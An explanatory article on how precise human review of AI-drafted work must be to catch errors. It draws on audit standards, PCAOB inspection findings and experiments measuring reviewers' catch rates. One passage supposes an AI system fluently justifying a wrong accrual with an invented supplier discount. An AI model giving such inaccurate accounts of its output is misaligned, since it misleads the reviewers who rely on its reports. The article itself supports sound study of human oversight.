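# How Precise Human Review of AI Outputs Must Be to Catch Errors

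## What it means for a human review to be precise

A human review of AI output is a person's check of an AI system's work before anyone acts on it. Its precision is the smallest error of a stated kind that people can count on it to catch, and how reliably it does so. The idea comes from company auditing. Public companies rely on managers to review figures prepared by others, and American auditors must judge whether those reviews would catch a serious mistake. The same problem arises when an AI system prepares the figures.

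At a hypothetical company, an AI system drafts 400 expense accruals a month. An accrual is an estimate of a cost the company has incurred but has not yet been billed for, such as a consultant's last three weeks of work. Twenty of the 400 are wrong, each by $100,000, an error large enough to matter to the people who use the accounts. A manager reviews and approves the batch before it enters the ledger.

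Suppose two managers, Marta and Owen, do the job in alternate months. Marta reads down the list and checks whether each amount looks plausible for that supplier at that time of year. Owen opens the contract behind each accrual, works out what the company should owe, and looks for the cause of any difference over $50,000. Marta finds 4 of the 20 errors, the ones that look odd at a glance. Owen finds 18 and misses the other two because he misreads the contracts. Without netting overstatements against understatements, Marta leaves $1.6 million of error in the ledger and Owen leaves $200,000.

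Both managers sign the same form, so an auditor who looks only at the form cannot tell the two months apart. In 2013, the staff of the US audit regulator warned auditors about relying on it. The Center for Audit Quality summarized the warning for its member audit firms in *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013), writing that confirming a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works.

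### The terms, with the example's numbers

The error rate is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before review: 20 of 400, or 5%. The catch rate is the share of the errors present that the review finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong. Owen has some of these, because a few of the contracts on file predate an amendment and the AI system's figure was right all along. The escape rate is the share of all outputs that are still wrong after review:

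escape rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

For Owen that is 5% × (1 − 0.9), or 0.5%. The formula holds if someone corrects every error the reviewer finds and nobody makes a correct accrual wrong during the review.

| | Marta (plausibility) | Owen (contracts) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, of 20 | 4 | 18 |
| Catch rate | 20% | 90% |
| Sound accruals flagged, of 380 | 1 | 19 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.3% | 5% |
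| Wrong accruals left in the ledger | 16 | 2 |
| Escape rate | 4% | 0.5% |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 80% | 49% |

The escape rate depends on the AI system as much as on the reviewer. If a better model cut the error rate to 1%, Marta's escape rate would fall to 0.8%, close to Owen's current rate, even though her reviewing had not improved. So a ledger with few errors is weak evidence of a good review.

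A material error is one large enough to change what a user of the output would decide. Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020), in *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, describe a material amount as one that would change an investor's decision. They add that in practice accountants tend to judge materiality by size, and that the managers they interviewed objected to this. The managers' usual example was the write-down of goodwill (the premium paid for an acquired business), which can be enormous but which investors often ignore. The running example assumes that $100,000 is material.

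The investigation threshold is the size or kind of discrepancy at which the reviewer must stop and find the cause. Owen's is $50,000, and Marta has none. A review's precision differs from its threshold because it depends on which errors the reviewer catches when applying that threshold. Owen's record supports the claim that his review catches a $100,000 departure from the contract about nine times in ten. The batch contained no $60,000 errors, so the record doesn't show how often he would catch one. Errors of $40,000 pass through by design because they are below his threshold.

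The words "of a stated kind" also matter, because a review that is precise about wrong amounts can still be useless for finding missing ones. Suppose the AI system overlooks a supplier and drafts no accrual for it. Owen starts from the 400 drafts, so he has no line to trace and will miss the omission whether it is worth $100,000 or $10 million.

In a real company, nobody knows that there are 20 errors. Marta knows only about the 4 she found and may reasonably think she is doing well. To calculate a catch rate, someone has to know how many errors there were to find. One way to know is to use planted errors, which are errors put into an output on purpose to see whether the review finds them. The company might alter ten sound accruals by $100,000 each before the batch reaches Marta, count how many she flags, and then restore the true figures.

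Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Marta is more exposed to it than Owen because she has no figure of her own to compare with the AI system's. After some months of mostly sound drafts, she may start to judge what is plausible by the system's figures.

### The other meaning of precision

In machine learning, precision is the share of flagged items that really are errors. It doesn't count missed errors, so a reviewer who flagged only one glaring mistake a month would score 100%. This measure, shown in the bottom row of the table, ranks Marta above Owen because four of her five flags are real errors, against 18 of his 37, even though she leaves eight times as many errors in the ledger.

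The machine-learning measure is still useful because it tracks wasted effort. About half of Owen's flags lead to work that leaves the AI system's figure unchanged. But a manager deciding whether to rely on a review needs to know what share of errors it misses. The catch rate, which is called recall in machine learning, gives that information.

### Where auditors got the idea

Internal control over financial reporting consists of the procedures a company's top executives put in place to give reasonable assurance that its published accounts are reliable. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of a US public company to assess each year whether those procedures work. If the company is above a certain size, its outside auditor must also report on them.

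Many of the procedures are mechanical, such as a system that blocks a second payment of the same invoice. A management review control relies on judgment. A manager reviews figures or estimates, and the company counts on that review to prevent or detect misstatements in its accounts. Typically, the manager compares spending with the budget, compares this quarter with the last one, or considers whether an estimate is reasonable. In Fogarty and colleagues' definition, knowledgeable staff look for misstatements "at an appropriate level of precision". Accruals are estimates, so Marta and Owen are both performing a management review control.

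The regulator in this field, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), oversees the audits of public companies and of registered brokers and dealers. It registers audit firms, writes the standards they must follow, inspects their work and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its rules.

*AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for audits of internal control, grades company-wide controls partly by precision. Some controls, such as the general attitude of senior management, affect the chance of catching a misstatement only indirectly. Others monitor other controls and may reveal a breakdown, but aren't precise enough to rely on alone. Some are precise enough that, if they adequately address a risk, the auditor need not test any other control over it. The standard gives no numbers for these levels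 of precision. Its appendix of definitions has no entry for precision, and a note allows auditors to judge whether a misstatement is reasonably possible without assigning a percentage.

A definition that includes "how reliably" therefore requires more than the auditing rules do. That may be too strict for a one-off valuation of an acquired business, since nobody can compute a catch rate from a single case. Computing one is much more feasible with 400 similar drafts every month.

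### Reviewer, tester, inspector

This system has three levels of checking. The reviewer, whom auditors call the control owner, checks the work. In the example, the reviewer is Marta or Owen. The tester, here the company's outside auditor, checks whether the review works. The inspector, from the PCAOB, checks whether the auditor tested the review properly.

Testing a review is different from redoing it. An auditor may recheck some of the accruals as part of auditing the accounts, but under AS 2201 the auditor may not conclude from finding no misstatements there that the review is effective. The auditor has to test the review directly, because the AI system may simply have made no errors that month. Similarly, a company has a material weakness if it is reasonably possible that its controls would fail to prevent a material misstatement or catch it in time, whether or not one has occurred. If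 no other control would catch what Marta misses, her review would be a weakness even in a month when all 400 drafts were right.

Inspectors are another step removed from the review. They have the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, but no direct access to its books or managers. When they report, as in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), that an auditor did not evaluate the specific steps a control owner took, they are criticizing the auditor's evidence, and the control owner's review may have been as good as Owen's.

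The weak point in this arrangement is the tester. If the tester accepts the signed form, the audit file won't show the difference between Marta's months and Owen's, and the inspector can say only that the evidence is missing. A company that uses AI outside its accounts may have no tester, which leaves only the form. An internal audit team, or any competent person who did not do the review, could serve as the tester.

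### Three questions for any review

Whoever does the testing needs answers to three questions:

1. What does the reviewer examine?
2. When does the reviewer stop and investigate?
3. What shows that the reviewer would catch an error?

The regulator's 2013 alert, in CAQ's summary, listed six factors that affect a review's precision, and they fit under these questions fairly well. Three concern what the reviewer examines: the objective of the review, how far the figures are aggregated, and how closely the review relates to the particular claim at risk (that an amount is right, say, or that nothing is missing). Aggregation can reduce precision the most. If ten of the accruals are $100,000 too high and ten are $100,000 too low, the monthly total is correct, and a manager who reviews only the total will see nothing wrong however carefully they look. Owen's work is also only as good as the contract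 file. According to the same summary, when a review uses data or reports from a company's systems, auditors also need to test the controls over those.

The second question also covers the criteria for investigation and how predictable the reviewer's expectations are. Predictability limits how strict the criteria can usefully be. Owen can use a $50,000 threshold because a contract determines what the company should owe, with a margin of error well below $50,000. If an electricity bill varies by $150,000 from month to month, comparing it with last month's bill cannot distinguish a $100,000 error from ordinary variation. A lower threshold would only produce more false alarms. The reviewer would need a better expectation, perhaps based on meter readings.

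The remaining factor is consistency of performance, which leads to the third question. AS 2201 has the auditor test both design and operation. To test design, the auditor checks whether the review would catch material errors if a competent person with the right authority carried it out as prescribed. To test operation, the auditor checks whether such a person actually carries it out that way. Marta's review fails on design because she could do it faithfully every month and still miss most of the errors. Owen's would fail on operation in a busy month when he opened half the contracts and signed for all of them.

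The standard also ranks the kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, reading the documents they leave, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Fogarty and colleagues held 32 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and with those companies' auditors. The accounting staff complained that auditors wanted ever more detailed records of how a manager had reached a judgment, and that this raised costs with little gain. The sample is small and includes no regulators. Still, the complaint is plausible for a review like Marta's, because a longer memo about why the amounts seemed reasonable would not change how many errors she finds.

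Having a second person repeat a review is the strongest kind of evidence on the list, but it is less reliable when the reviewers judge only plausibility. Someone who repeats Marta's reading may miss the same 16 errors, and their agreement would seem to confirm her result. Repeating Owen's work is more informative because the contracts give an answer that doesn't depend on either reader's impression. To test Marta's review, the tester needs to know the number and size of the errors beforehand.

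## What audit inspectors find wrong with management reviews

In August 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published reports on its 2025 inspections of the six largest US audit firms. Four of these firms, the Big Four, are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Together they audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. Inspectors examined parts of 64 audits at each of the four. They concluded that in 20 of those 256 audits the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence. Part I.A of each firm's report describes these cases and identifies each company only by a letter and an industry.

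In 7 of the 20, inspectors made the same complaint in nearly the same words. The auditor had chosen a management review to test but "did not evaluate the specific review procedures" that the control owner performed. In the running example, the auditor would know that someone had reviewed the accruals but not whether that person had reviewed them Marta's way or Owen's.

### What the auditor has to establish

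Inspectors tag each finding with the paragraph of the standard that the auditor breached, and most findings about reviews fall under one of three paragraphs of the PCAOB's AS 2201.

Under paragraph .39, the auditor must test the controls that matter to whether the company has dealt with the risk of misstatement in each relevant assertion, meaning a particular claim implied by the accounts. The auditor can skip redundant controls, but each risk needs at least one tested control. If the auditor tests only Owen's check of amounts, no tested control covers the risk that the AI system left out a supplier. The size of that error is also harder to bound because, according to the standard, an overstatement generally can't exceed the recorded amount, while an understatement like this one can.

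The grades of precision in paragraph .23 affect this choice. Suppose the company's finance chief compares total accruals of $30 million with the budget each month and asks about any difference above $3 million. All 20 errors could run in the same direction and total $2 million without prompting a question. The finance chief's check has some value as a monitor because it would reveal a much larger breakdown, such as someone posting the whole batch twice. But the auditor would still have to test Owen's review. The check also could not make up for a weakness in Marta's, because under paragraph .68 a compensating control must itself be precise enough to catch a material misstatement.

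Paragraph .42 covers a review's design, and paragraph .44 covers its operation. A finding that cites both usually means the auditor established neither whether the review would work if people followed it nor whether they did follow it. A finding that cites only .44 concerns whether people followed the review.

The evidence an auditor needs grows with the risk that the control will fail and that the failure will matter. The standard's risk factors include a history of errors in the account, the amount of judgment involved, and whether the control depends on a person. A review of AI-drafted estimates with a 5% error rate would be high-risk on all three. Under the standard, a control can still be effective despite occasional deviations, and an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control fails than that it works.

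### Reasonable compared with what?

Issuer B, a KPMG audit client, was a financial company that managed certain assets for its customers. Access to the assets required passwords on mobile devices, and the company secured recovery information in case the devices became unusable. Reviewers at the company checked who had access to that information. According to the PCAOB, KPMG tested this check without evaluating how the reviewers decided whether the access, including its duration, was reasonable.

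The defect is that no one knows what standard the reviewers applied. They may have compared each name with current job duties and each end date with a policy, or they may have looked for names that seemed odd. The same problem arises if a company lets an AI agent read its contracts and post entries to its ledger, and a manager approves the agent's permissions every quarter. A tester needs to know what the manager compares each permission with, and what would make a permission too broad or too old.

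Inspectors found the same defect where managers reviewed forecasts. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) describes an energy company, also called Issuer B, that had bought oil and gas properties. Its managers reviewed future production volumes based on specialists' estimates of the reserves. PwC didn't evaluate how the managers assessed the non-financial assumptions behind those volumes. At Issuer C, a consumer company, PwC didn't evaluate how reviewers judged a revenue growth rate or the adjustments that turned a profit report into a cash-flow forecast.

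The oil case is the closest of these to a manager reviewing an AI system's forecast. The manager receives a technical estimate from someone who may know more about the subject. The manager can easily check the arithmetic, but that doesn't test the assumption the answer depends on.

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists frequent problems in auditors' testing of management reviews. Some auditors did not evaluate how reviewers had assessed the assumptions in securities valuations, or the growth and cost projections in impairment analyses, which test whether an asset is still worth its recorded value. Some also did not test whether the review covered the method behind an estimate as well as the numbers. An AI system can apply the wrong accounting method without making an arithmetic error, and a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will approve the result.

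KPMG made a different mistake with another control at Issuer B. It didn't test how the company approved transactions until after year-end, and did nothing to establish that the control hadn't changed since year-end. A company could make the same mistake with AI work by testing a review in March and relying on the result for the previous December, although it had switched to a new model in January.

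### Where the comparison figures come from

The benchmark a reviewer uses may itself be unreliable. Issuer E, a health-care company audited by KPMG, recorded inventory at standard costs (preset costs per unit) and periodically adjusted them to actual costs. Managers reviewed the actual costs and their variances from the standard costs. KPMG didn't evaluate how the managers checked that the information in the variance analysis was accurate and complete, or how they decided whether the actual costs belonged in inventory.

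The first fault is especially dangerous when an AI system prepares both sides of a comparison. Suppose the system also writes a summary of each contract, and in a busy month Owen compares the accruals with the summaries instead of the contracts. The system misreads a monthly fee of $150,000 as $50,000 and uses the wrong figure in both the summary and the accrual. Owen sees no difference because the two figures aren't independent, so a $100,000 error passes a review with a $50,000 threshold.

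The second fault would remain even if Owen went back to the contracts. An accrual can match the contract to the dollar and still be wrong if the consultant won't do the work until next month.

Original documents need checking too. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) describes a financial company, Issuer C, that recorded some revenue based on the date a contract took effect. Deloitte tested controls over the revenue but none over the accuracy of those dates. Owen has a similar problem with contracts that predate an amendment. So far they have caused only false alarms, but an old contract could also match a wrong accrual and hide the error.

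The 2025 case closest to the running example is from EY. The PCAOB (2026) reports that Issuer B, a consumer company, accrued for sales incentives it owed to customers. Managers reviewed the accruals together with the customer-level budgets used to develop them. EY did not evaluate how the managers judged those budgets reasonable, or the controls over certain data the managers relied on. If Marta compared the AI system's accruals with a budget, the comparison would improve her review only to the extent that the budget was accurate.

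Inspectors also vary their selections by picking parts of an audit that they rarely examine. In 2024, 10% of these selections led to a deficiency. PCAOB staff found that the deficiencies from 2022 to 2024 were largely in accruals, debt, equity and expenses. Accruals get less attention than revenue, which may partly explain the deficiencies there.

### After the reviewer spots a difference

Issuer F, an industrial company audited by KPMG, compared the recorded costs of its long-lived assets with the budgeted amounts. KPMG tested this review but didn't evaluate what the reviewer did to investigate variances. Inspectors faulted EY for a similar omission at its Issuer A, an insurance client, where the variances were in the data behind an actuarial valuation.

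A reviewer who notices a variance still has to find its cause. If the reviewer only asks the preparer for an explanation and files the answer, they may approve an error they had already spotted. This mistake is easy to make with an AI system, which can explain a wrong figure as quickly and fluently as a right one. Suppose Owen asks why an accrual is $100,000 below the contract, and the system answers that the supplier granted a discount. To check that answer, Owen has to find the supplier's letter or call the supplier. A tester can take a few flagged items and check what evidence the reviewer used to resolve each one.

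Issuer F also had a reviewer who checked that staff had properly tested and approved changes to an IT system before putting them into use. KPMG didn't evaluate how that reviewer reached a conclusion. The PCAOB held that this also undermined KPMG's test of an automated control over purchases, because that control used data from the same system.

The counterpart in AI work is an update to the model, its instructions or the documents it can search. Without evidence that a person tested the new version properly, last year's error rate may no longer apply. There is also less reason to trust later checks that use the system's output.

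### The part nobody reached

At KPMG's Issuer G, a lender, an internal team reviewed the risk ratings on a sample of commercial loans every year. The lender used the ratings in estimating future credit losses. The audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts, had approved a plan listing the lending units to review. The team didn't finish all of them, and KPMG didn't evaluate the shortfall. The finding cites only paragraph .44, which is consistent with inspectors raising no objection to the plan itself.

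Unfinished work lowers the catch rate in a way that is simple to calculate:

overall catch rate = share of outputs reviewed × catch rate on those outputs

If Owen reaches 300 of the 400 accruals and still catches 90% of the errors among them, his overall catch rate is 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5%. The escape rate rises from 0.5% to about 1.6%. This assumes the errors are spread evenly. If he leaves the hardest contracts until last and runs out of time, the figures will be worse. A company that samples AI outputs by department has the same problem when reviewers skip a department but the sign-off still covers the whole sampling plan.

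Wrongly trusting one check can also weaken the checks that follow. In its audit of Issuer A, Deloitte tested no control over the prices that some business units used to record revenue. It then chose a sample of revenue for one unit as if it could rely on the controls, and the PCAOB judged the sample too small. A company makes the same error when it cuts spot checks of AI work because a manager reviews everything, but has never tested the manager's review.

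### What a finding can show

A Part I.A finding is a serious criticism of an audit. In the view of PCAOB staff, it means that when the auditor signed the opinion, nobody could rely on it for reasonable assurance. The finding is much weaker evidence about the company. The auditor often does more work afterward, which may confirm the original opinion or uncover a misstatement, and inspectors usually can't tell beforehand which it will be. Issuer G is unusual because the published finding establishes that the company's review was incomplete, though it doesn't show that any loan had the wrong rating.

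According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), inspectors reviewed 312 audits at the six largest firms in 2025, and only one resulted in a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The center represents the audit profession and has an interest in a reassuring figure, but the PCAOB's reports on the Big Four also contain little evidence of misstated accounts. They mention one restatement, by a PwC client that had wrongly classified convertible debt as a long-term liability, and the PCAOB describes that correction as unrelated to its inspection. Another PwC client corrected a disclosure in a later filing in connection with the inspection, without restating, so a count of restatements misses some of the errors that are discovered.

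We can't conclude that the reviews worked in the other 311 cases, because inspectors don't recalculate a company's accounts, and a company can restate only an error that somebody has found. If Marta leaves 16 wrong accruals in the ledger and nobody looks again, the company won't restate anything. The seven findings about review procedures show that professional testers, even with a detailed standard and the threat of inspection, can test a review without learning what the reviewer does. They don't show that seven companies had reviewers like Marta.

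### Why companies and auditors disagree about paperwork

Findings like these affect what auditors ask of companies, and many companies think the demands have gone too far. Fogarty and colleagues, whose interviews ran from April 2018 to October 2019, describe how the demands grow. When inspectors fault one audit for thin evidence, the audit firm adds a requirement to its guidance and training for every audit, and individual auditors may apply it more strictly than the inspectors intended. Auditors often add to the documentation from year to year and seldom remove anything, and some files record which school a reviewer attended.

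Auditors now believe they must document the precision of every significant judgment in a review, and that inspectors will treat an unrecorded step as not performed. The companies see expectations changing while the written standard stays the same. They also find that each added detail about a subjective judgment leads to more questions, which need more documentation. Many of the auditors agreed that the extra documentation was bringing diminishing returns, so the companies' dispute is partly with the inspectors.

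Managers and auditors also disagreed about how much weight to give the control environment, which includes the attitude of senior executives and the expertise of staff. Managers wanted it to count, but auditors gave it little weight because they found its precision hard to measure. AS 2201 partly supports the auditors, since it treats many such controls as having only an indirect effect on whether anyone catches a misstatement. An honest and experienced finance department is a good reason to expect careful reviewing, but it doesn't establish whether Marta would catch a $100,000 error.

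AS 2201 ranks documents above observation as evidence, but Fogarty and colleagues argue that observation can be better evidence of judgment in subjective reviews. An auditor who sits in on a review meeting can hear the reasoning, which initials on a document don't show. Some companies already invite their auditors to these meetings. The researchers acknowledge that managers might settle everything beforehand without the auditor. People may also review more carefully when an auditor is in the room.

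The companies have a point about volume, but an auditor who knew what the reviewer compared, with which data, and what the reviewer did about differences would have answered most of the 2025 findings, which weren't about thin files as such. The researchers recommend recording the inputs, steps and criteria of a review, which is most of what a written specification needs. Two bodies with a stake in lower costs, the Center for Audit Quality and a research foundation affiliated with an association of financial executives, commissioned the study. It doesn't measure whether well-documented reviews catch more errors. A company that reviews 400 AI drafts a month could test this by planting errors in some of them.

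### Why the deficiency rates fell

The share of inspected Big Four audits with a Part I.A finding fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for each firm:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
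| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Findings about internal control fell even faster. Inspectors cited AS 2201 in Part I.A of the four largest firms' reports 105 times for 2024 and 27 times for 2025. At EY, the number fell from 54 to 4.

The firms attribute the improvement to better auditing. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, and Deloitte credited an approach that combines professional judgment with AI. PCAOB staff attributed the earlier improvement, in 2024, to more in-person collaboration, more training for junior staff, closer supervision and larger central teams for audit quality.

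A commentator on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), a Columbia Law School site, suggested that the PCAOB may have become more lenient after the Securities and Exchange Commission replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. The rate fell to 8%, but at the previous year's pace it would have fallen only to 14%. The report dates were also unusual, because all four reports on the 2024 inspections bore the same date, while those on the 2025 inspections ranged from May 21 for KPMG and Deloitte to July 22 for EY. Firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and the commentator thought it plausible that the board had removed some, but acknowledged that this was speculation about a confidential process.

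Chance is a poor explanation for the Big Four's fall in deficient audits. The commentator had Claude, an AI model, calculate the odds of so large a fall by chance, checked the result, and reported 1 in 14,000. A standard test on the published counts, which fell from 50 deficient audits of 255 to 20 of 256, gives odds of the same order.

Those odds don't rule out that inspectors changed which audits they chose, since they pick most audits for their apparent risk. The rest, picked at random or to study a particular topic, provide a rough check. Among these, 12 of 59 Big Four audits had a Part I.A finding in 2023, 5 of 63 in 2024 and 1 of 64 in 2025. The numbers are small, but the fall doesn't seem to come only from inspectors choosing easier audits among the risky ones.

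The timing weakens the theory that a new board deleted the findings. EY forecast a deficiency rate below 10% on October 1, 2025, before the new chair and his first new colleagues took office in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). A rate below 10% means at most 6 deficient audits out of EY's 64, and the final report has 3. Unless EY was already counting on winning its challenges, late deletions could explain only a small part of the fall from 18 deficient audits the year before. While the 2025 inspections were still under way, the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, also said he expected rates to fall again, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

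Even so, inspectors under political pressure may have raised fewer objections during the inspections themselves. The commentator had also complained that the PCAOB, unlike the year before, offered no staff analysis of the improvement. Its staff did publish a report in October 2026, which described continued improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). But the regulator's own report can't settle whether the regulator has become more lenient. Someone outside the PCAOB would have to reinspect a sample of the same audit files and compare the findings.

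Better auditing probably explains much of the fall, since the firms and the regulator expected it early and all six firms improved. But the rates don't reliably show whether managers' reviews have become more precise, because an auditor can pass an inspection by documenting that a review is either weak or strong. Later rates may also be harder to compare with these, because the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans in June 2026 to revamp the inspection program (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

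## How many AI errors people catch when they review

The PCAOB's inspection reports don't give the share of errors that the companies' reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many they had missed. Researchers can calculate that share in experiments, where they plant the errors themselves or use AI faults they have already confirmed.

In three experiments, people missed more than half of the errors in the AI outputs they reviewed. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked people with teaching experience to check the scores an AI system had given to educational videos. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked programmers to judge short AI-written statements of what a piece of code should do. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had programmers check and hand over code from an AI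 agent, some of which contained a hidden defect.

| | Reviewers | Wrong AI outputs | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 12 teaching experts | 26 planted scores | 44% | 10% |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | 26 faulty statements | 49% | 26% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 71 tasks with a planted defect | 39% (fixed) | does not apply |

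The last study has no false-alarm rate because its programmers didn't mark code as right or wrong. They either fixed the defect before handing over the code or left it in.

### Where the 44% comes from

EduPanel is an AI system that scores a video from 1 to 5 on each of ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Dong and colleagues recruited 12 experts from universities in Taiwan, who first scored 12 videos without seeing the AI's scores. The experts then saw each AI score with the reasons for it, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by two points or more. They told the experts to verify the scores rather than copy them, but didn't mention the planted errors.

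An error counted as caught if the expert rated their agreement as 1 or 2. By that measure, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors, but they also gave a 1 or 2 in 10% of their judgments of 80 sound scores. A looser cutoff would have raised both rates, so neither is very informative on its own.

At these rates, a reviewer of the 400 accruals would find about 9 of the 20 errors and miss about 11, leaving $1.1 million of error in the ledger. The reviewer would also question 38 sound accruals. The escape rate would be 2.8%, between Marta's 4% and Owen's 0.5%. Even if every error were equally hard to find, the number missed would vary by chance from month to month, mostly between 7 and 15.

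The experts caught 29% of errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, which is the full width of the scale. The review was therefore unreliable even for the largest possible errors.

Part of the reason is that the experts' own scores were rough. Before seeing the AI's scores, the experts differed from the reference score by 0.87 points on average and agreed with one another only moderately. Someone whose estimate is off by nearly a point will often find a two-point error plausible.

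For this task, 44% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers discarded planted errors if the experts' consensus was unclear or if spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. Real AI errors aren't filtered this way, and the experts did have gaps in their knowledge. In one video on cell division, the narrator put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI system flagged the error.

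### From noticing an error to correcting it

The experts seldom changed their own scores, even when they disagreed with the AI. They revised 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was sound. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad output without changing their scores.

In that experiment, leaving the rating alone was often the right response. For example, an expert who had given a video a 4 and then saw a planted 1 only had to keep the 4. When experts revised a score beside a planted error, about one in six revisions moved the score toward the error and away from the reference.

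With an approval, by contrast, the AI system's accrual goes into the ledger unless Owen changes it, so an error he notices but leaves alone is recorded just like one he never saw.

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their programmers through each step from checking the code to fixing it. Each programmer used an AI agent to write six short Python functions. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers warned the programmers in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

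In 65 of the 71 attempts at these tasks, the programmer went beyond the automatic checks. But in 23 attempts, they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They looked at this evidence but didn't see what it meant in 5 attempts. They recognized the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26 of those. Two more fixes were made in other ways, for a total of 28.

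In one task, which was similar to accounting, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but testing a canceled charge would not. Similarly, someone reviewing accruals could check every price against its contract and still miss a credit note.

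The catch rate that matters for the ledger is therefore a product:

share of errors corrected = share noticed × share of the noticed errors that the reviewer corrects

If the reviewer who notices 44% of the errors corrects those at the same rate as these programmers (26 out of 30), about 12 wrong accruals remain uncorrected instead of 11.

Kaufman and Murali tested only whether people notice errors. Programmers in their study saw a function and an AI-written assertion, a line of code that signals an error if the function's result breaks a stated rule. Each judged ten assertions, with correct and incorrect ones balanced. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. Random guessing would also lead to rejecting about half of the incorrect assertions, but about half of the correct ones too.

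Catch rates varied widely between functions. One function listed the items that two lists have in common, and its faulty assertion failed only when an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw that assertion noticed the fault. For a function that matches parentheses, 82% rejected the faulty assertion, but the same share rejected the correct one. They seem to have distrusted any assertion about that function, which gives a high catch rate without any ability to tell faulty assertions from correct ones.

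### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical researchers usually measure whether the doctor's final answer was right, which only approximates how often doctors catch AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases each and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

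The physicians whose chatbot gave only sound advice named the right leading diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those whose chatbot gave flawed advice in some cases. If the second group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, it was right in about 62% of the flawed ones. That 62% isn't the share of errors physicians caught, because a physician could ignore the chatbot and never see the bad advice.

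*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians on errors that an AI system had made on its own. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw the system's answer with its sources and could change theirs. Overall, their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the system's was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). This percentage overstates the share of AI errors they would catch, because it leaves out every case in which the physician's first answer was also wrong.

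Two medical results look much better. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read lung samples with and without AI help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. By a strict definition, adopting the AI's error made the pathologist's reading worse in only 12 of those. That count excludes cases where the pathologist would have been wrong anyway, so this isn't a 90% catch rate. According to the review *For the record*, human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

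In the lung trial, the pathologist could inspect the sample itself, just as Owen can open the contract. Errors in the speech-recognition notes were so common that a reader had good reason to expect them. *For the record* adds that omissions may be especially hard to identify, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

### Lawyers and missing figures

Human review of AI-written text has failed many times in court filings. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 filings that cited fabricated authorities. The filers either didn't check the citations or checked them badly. We can't calculate a catch rate from these failures because nobody knows how many fabricated citations other filers removed before filing.

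*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examined the New York courts' rules on AI and found that they rely on careful human review without evidence of how often it works. The paper separates errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent missing from the draft. A lawyer can check a cited case by looking it up, but has to redo the research to find a missing one.

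### Automation bias or a hard task?

A reviewer may miss an error because the AI's answer swayed them, which is automation bias, or because they couldn't have got the answer right alone. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to know how the same people perform without seeing the wrong answer.

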